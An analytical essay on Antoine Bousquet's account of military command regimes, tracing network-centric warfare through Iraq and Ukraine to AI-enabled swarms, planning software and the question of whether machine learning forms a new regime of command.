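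Bousquet's 2008 article lists four weaknesses of the doctrine. A network that lets units talk to each other also lets generals watch and micromanage them. Troops who depend on a shared information grid are vulnerable if an enemy disrupts it, and they may lose the ability to work with only local knowledge. The doctrine's supporters treated Boyd's loop as only a matter of speed, and they still hoped that technology would permanently remove uncertainty from war.

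The micromanagement appeared early, in Afghanistan, where Predator drones sent live video to the Pentagon and to a headquarters in Florida. The video was of little use to soldiers on the ground, and it tempted senior staff to direct the fighting themselves. Under *Auftragstaktik*, the captain at the river made the decision because he knew more about the bridge than anyone above him. The theorists of network-centric warfare accepted that senior headquarters might now have the best information, which removes much of the reason for leaving the decision to the captain.

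Sensors could also still be fooled. In the 1999 war over Kosovo, Serbian forces used decoys and camouflage against NATO aircraft. NATO initially counted 120 tanks hit, but *Newsweek* reported the next year that US Air Force investigators had found the remains of only 14. Chuck Spinney, a close collaborator of Boyd's, saw the networked systems of the period as further versions of Igloo White.

But Bousquet's argument from the ants is weaker than his argument about generals. A doctrine can misread complexity theory and still work, and people can use a shared picture in ways that ants can't. German tank commanders had more freedom in the Second World War partly because radio kept them in touch. Arquilla and Ronfeldt argued that the real gains came from combining decentralisation with a good overview for those at the top. Bousquet accepted in the thesis that this might be possible, though he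 thought the historical record gave little reason to expect the American hierarchy to hold back from intervening.

### Did networks replace central control?

Networks replaced computerised control in military writing much more than in practice. The quick advance on Baghdad in 2003 at first looked like a triumph for network-centric warfare. Then an insurgency tied the army down, and Bousquet said in the Swedish Defence University interview that references to the doctrine soon disappeared. He concluded that network-centric warfare had largely continued cybernetic warfare, with the same demand for information and the same tendency to centralise, and that Iraq had become a new Vietnam.

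General John Abizaid, who had commanded American operations in the region, said of the insurgents and jihadists that "this enemy is better networked than we are". He concluded instead that the United States needed a better network of its own. Clare, who served in operations from the Gulf War to Afghanistan, at first thought that Bousquet had criticised network-centric warfare too harshly. But he too writes that it failed, and blames a hierarchy that talked about decentralising while it centralised.

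Iraq, like Vietnam, is ambiguous evidence. The invasion went well and the occupation went badly, much as central control had worked in the desert in 1991 and failed in the jungle in Vietnam. That fits Bousquet's view that the doctrine was cybernetic warfare under a new name, but it also fits the simpler view that no way of organising an army could have made up for the political mistakes of the occupation. The Predator feeds are better evidence for Bousquet because they show that the network increased interference from above.

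By 2022 Bousquet thought the chaoplexic regime had arrived, at least as a way of thinking. He told the Swedish Defence University that chaoplexity "still remains the only game in town". Counterinsurgency, counterterrorism and later plans for competition with other great powers all emphasised networks and decentralisation. But he also said Western armies had pursued the idea for 20 to 30 years without realising its promise, and he suspected that state hierarchies might make it unattainable.

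The war in Ukraine seemed to be another success for the idea. In the E-International Relations interview, Bousquet noted that commentators quickly credited Ukraine's early victories to decentralised command and blamed Russia's failures on its hierarchy. He thought this explanation was probably too simple, but saw their readiness to offer it as a sign of how far chaoplexity still dominates military thought.

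## What does the scheme say about AI in military command?

Bousquet places AI inside the network regime. In his 2024 interview with E-International Relations, he said that robotics and AI had become central to a new wave of military concepts as the United States turned from counterterrorism to competition with other great powers. He named three. Mosaic warfare would replace a few expensive platforms with many cheap units that commanders can recombine like tiles. Decision-centric warfare aims to make good decisions faster than the enemy while making the enemy's decisions harder. Hyperwar is combat at machine speed, with people making few of the choices. Bousquet thinks all three "draw from the deep well of chaoplexity".

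This claim is about where the concepts come from, and it leaves open how an army equipped with AI would behave. Network-centric warfare drew on complexity theory too, but Bousquet thinks it mostly led to more central control.

He has also considered what might happen if the concepts worked. The conclusion of his second edition is titled "An Autonomous S(war)m Machine", and he reused the title, with a question mark added, for a 2024 chapter in the *Routledge Handbook of the Future of Warfare*, edited by Gruszczak and Kaempf. The pun refers to the "war machine" of the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who thought a state can tame armed force but never fully absorb it. Bousquet's chapter describes an extreme case in which a swarm controls itself so completely that "there would be no outside from which to exert control over it" (quoted in Hälterlein's *The more-than-human biopolitics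 of swarming*, 2025). Bousquet had already wondered whether an army without a hierarchy would still obey the state, and such a swarm would raise the same problem even though it had no soldiers.

The Swedish Defence University's *New research network to explore AI and warfare* (2026) announced that Bousquet and his colleague Matthew Ford would lead AI-WAR, a three-year network, from July 2026. In the announcement, Bousquet called for more research from the social sciences and humanities but did not say which regime AI belongs to.

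### AI as a return to central control

Other scholars' work supports a less flattering reading, in which AI revives the computer regime. In Igloo White, a control centre turned sensor signals into targets. Modern forces have far more sensors and use machine learning to sort the data. The Pentagon's Project Maven, which the Belfer Center dates to April 2017, began by applying machine learning to drone video.

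Christoph Ernst, a media scholar at the University of Bonn, finds the old promise of information superiority in European plans as well. His chapter in Bächle and Bareis's *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) examines the Future Combat Air System, a project of Germany, France and Spain with an estimated cost of €100 billion. The plan was to link a crewed fighter to a swarm of drones through a "combat cloud", a network that constantly exchanges data with central servers. The drones would do the simpler and more dangerous jobs while the crew supervised. He noticed that companies promoting such clouds praise information superiority about as enthusiastically as supporters of network-centric warfare did around 2000. He relies largely on advertising, which is better evidence of what the companies want to sell than of how the finished system would work.

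Ernst also thinks the worry about drones that kill without a human decision is too narrow. If software in the network has already identified a target and recommended an attack, a pilot who presses the button is relying on the software too. He therefore proposes looking for autonomy first in the network and then in the weapon. By this standard, keeping a person in every decision would not prevent a return to cybernetic warfare, since officers also made the decisions in Vietnam, using misleading figures.

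Competition makes such reliance more likely. An article in Ares & Athena (2024), a British Army research publication, argued that automated "kill chains" (the steps from finding a target to striking it) would rapidly defeat those that wait for human decisions. But it added that automated chains might become "too fast" to be useful, just as nuclear weapons became too big. *Promise or peril?* (McCauley, 2026) similarly warns that AI in decision support could change how commanders calculate the use of violence, with a risk of escalation.

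### Swarms and the problem of control

The case for a chaoplexic reading rests mainly on swarms. In swarm robotics, each robot senses its own surroundings, communicates with others nearby, and acts without central control or an overall picture. Such a swarm resembles an ant colony much more closely than network-centric warfare did.

The US Department of Defense tested 103 small Perdix drones together in 2016. Operators gave instructions to the swarm instead of to individual drones, and when a few drones dropped out, the others rearranged themselves to cover the gaps. A swarm of 103 drones has 5,253 possible pairs, far too many for a human controller to coordinate, so it relies on the drones coordinating locally with each other.

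Swarms have since reached the battlefield, though it is hard to know how well they organise themselves. Israel used a drone swarm to search for targets in Gaza in May 2021, and the swarm's manufacturer, Elbit Systems, credits it with complex collective behaviour. The German company Helsing says its HX-2 drones can form swarms and can find targets without a data link. Germany announced in November 2024 that it would send 4,000 of them to Ukraine. Hälterlein reports the companies' claims but cautions against taking them at face value.

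He mainly argues that a swarm that copies the adaptability of living things also copies their unpredictability. In a swarm, as in chaos theory, a small local change can have a large effect on the whole. Unwanted behaviour can come from interactions between drones, an operator's instructions, or surroundings that the designers did not foresee. The US Defense Science Board said in 2016 that it would be hard to predict whether a swarm's adaptations would help or harm a mission. At worst, the swarm could kill civilians or friendly troops. An operator who can abort the mission reduces this risk but can't remove it, because they have to notice the problem in time.

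Military researchers have responded with something like *Auftragstaktik* for machines, in which a person sets the goal and a swarm of robots works out the details. OFFSET, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, aimed to give small infantry units swarms of up to 250 robots for fighting in cities. Commanders would choose from a playbook of tactics, each built from simple behaviours that programmers can turn into algorithms.

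According to Hälterlein, a commander who governs a swarm too little lets harmful behaviour develop, while one who governs it too much destroys the adaptability that made it useful, or even causes the behaviour they were trying to prevent. He concludes that control now belongs to people and machines in combination, and that the laws of war need to deal with that combination. He worked from public documents, including doctrine, research reports and company statements, so his article is better evidence of how people think about swarms than of how swarms perform.

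The comparison with *Auftragstaktik* also has a limit. The German captain at the river knew the purpose of his order, so he could have recognised that the order no longer made sense. A swarm that pursues a goal without understanding the reason for it can change its method, but it can't judge whether the goal still makes sense. Arquilla and Ronfeldt saw part of this problem and wanted somebody to keep an overall view, which they called "topsight". Even these advocates of swarming would therefore have kept some of the central oversight that the computer regime provided.

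### How one system can do both

These readings are compatible, because an army can gather information at the centre while letting its units decide how to act. AI makes this combination easier.

DARPA's CODE programme is a small example. Its drones would continuously assess their own condition and surroundings, work out coordinated actions among themselves, and recommend these to one human supervisor, who would have the authority to approve or reject them.

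Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, apply a similar idea to a whole chain of command. They propose that AI should condense field reports on their way up and shorten guidance into a usable form on its way down to small units. This would give headquarters an overview and relieve the kind of message overload that the US Army suffered in Vietnam.

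But someone or something has to decide which details to leave out, and in Boyd's loop that decision is part of orientation. A system can therefore delegate action while centralising orientation. Suppose the central software misclassifies a refugee column as a retreating enemy. Ten units free to choose their own methods could then carry out well-coordinated attacks on the refugees. Delegation protects against the centre's mistakes only when the people or machines at the edge can use their own observations to challenge the picture they receive.

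*Auftragstaktik* gave officers some of this power, and one article, *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, suggests that Western armies' tradition of delegation puts them in a good position to use AI. This may be too optimistic, since AI would also give senior headquarters better tools for interfering, as live drone video did in Afghanistan.

### Asking Vietnam's questions of planning software

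AI has also entered military planning. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates "courses of action", the alternative plans that a staff prepares for a commander. The software can produce many options quickly, but the commander still has to choose among them.

US forces have tried related software in exercises. Defense.info's *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* (2026) reports that the Air Force used AI in wargames called Decision Advantage Sprints and cut evaluation time from several hours to a few minutes. The Army's Command and General Staff College used AI in a wargame in November 2025, and a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University uses language models to write and review scenarios. These experiments and training exercises are a good place to look for the mistakes of the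 1960s before lives depend on the software.

The Air Force measured speed, so its result doesn't show whether the quicker evaluations were right. In *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025) want smaller staffs built around AI agents. Their summary describes agents that "sense, decide, and act in milliseconds", leaving out orientation, as General Myers did. The Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026) is more cautious and warns that speed without judgement creates strategic risk.

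Accuracy is much harder to measure, partly because it depends on where an army uses the software. Imagine a program that correctly flags 95% of military trucks and wrongly flags 5% of civilian vehicles. If it examines 1,000 vehicles and half are military trucks, it flags 475 of those and 25 civilian vehicles, so 95% of its warnings are right. If only 20 of the 1,000 are military trucks, it flags 19 of those and 49 civilian vehicles, so only 28% of its warnings are right. With the same error rates, a smaller share of warnings will be right whenever targets are rarer. An enemy could cause this drop by hiding most of its trucks, even though the software would work as well as before. Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, found that the US Department of Defense lacks tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be in war. If she is right, commanders can't know in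 advance how far to trust them.

It also matters who can contradict the system's picture. A junior officer may know that a summary is wrong but have no way of telling the people who read it. An army could check whether units can see and correct what the software reports about them, and whether headquarters can read the original messages. It could also count how often staff reject the software's recommendations. A very low rate could mean either that the software is excellent or that approval has become a formality, so the army would need to compare the recommendations with what happened.

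The hardest test for an AI system is recognising that its model no longer fits the war. Johnson (2022) argues that AI cannot reliably replace human orientation. *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023) goes further and claims that the obstacle is logical. Machine learning works by induction, generalising from past cases, while command requires abduction, the search for the best explanation of incomplete and surprising evidence. On this view, more data and computing power would not help.

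That conclusion now looks too strong. Current language models often propose sensible explanations for unfamiliar facts, whatever we call their logic. But suggesting an explanation when asked is easier than noticing, unprompted, that the accepted one has failed. Wargame organisers could test this by changing the enemy's strategy halfway through without announcing it. They could record how long the software and the staff each took to detect the change, and whether staff using the software detected it sooner than staff without it.

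Defenders of the new AI systems can fairly reply that these systems handle unstructured information far better than 1960s computers did. A language model can read patrol reports, interrogations and even the "poetry" that McNamara refused to consider, and point out contradictions between them. It could easily have caught the impossible truck claims from Igloo White.

Using AI to compare reports removes one real cause of the failure in Vietnam, but people could have compared two truck counts without it. Better software doesn't change the incentives that inflated the body counts, and it may hide their effects if it turns thousands of dishonest reports into one fluent summary. It also can't settle whether force can achieve the war's political aim, although it could help someone make the argument.

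### Would learning machines make a fifth regime?

Machine learning would count as a fifth regime only if it brought a new science, machine, view of chaos and form of command, or at least most of these.

Its science is partly familiar. During training, software measures the error in a model's output and adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce it. For one setting $w$, a basic step is

$$w_{next} = w - \eta \frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

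where $E$ is the error and $\eta$ is a small positive number that determines the size of the step. If raising $w$ would increase the error, the step lowers $w$, and vice versa. This is the negative feedback of cybernetics. But no programmer writes the rules that the finished model follows. Its abilities emerge from the interaction of a huge number of settings, as in complexity science. Machine learning therefore mixes the ideas of the computer and network regimes.

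Military writers disagree about how much has changed. In *Algorithmic Warfare And Human-Machine Collaborative Battle Networks*, Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, describes what planners expected of algorithmic warfare. He calls it "the next logical evolutionary step" for networked forces, though one that might have revolutionary results. In *The Singleton Paradox*, Zweibelson (2023) thinks that AI may be entirely unlike earlier advances in warfare, including nuclear weapons. His argument depends heavily on a possible future AI, the "singleton" of his title, so it gives little reason to reclassify today's armies.

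Most current proposals for reform still use the language of networks. Jensen and Strohmeyer would replace the two-century-old staff system with alternatives they call "Networked, Relational, and Adaptive". Another article, *Beyond Linear Planning*, praises AI agents for "emergent decision making". This language supports Bousquet's view that soldiers still think about new technology in terms of chaoplexity.

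A new regime would be easier to recognise by a change in who understands what an army is doing. Frederick understood his own plan, *Auftragstaktik* relied on officers who knew the purpose of their orders, and even supporters of self-synchronisation wanted units to know their commander's intent. If commanders routinely acted on predictions that no one could explain, because those predictions kept proving right, they would be getting order without understanding it, which none of the four regimes describes.
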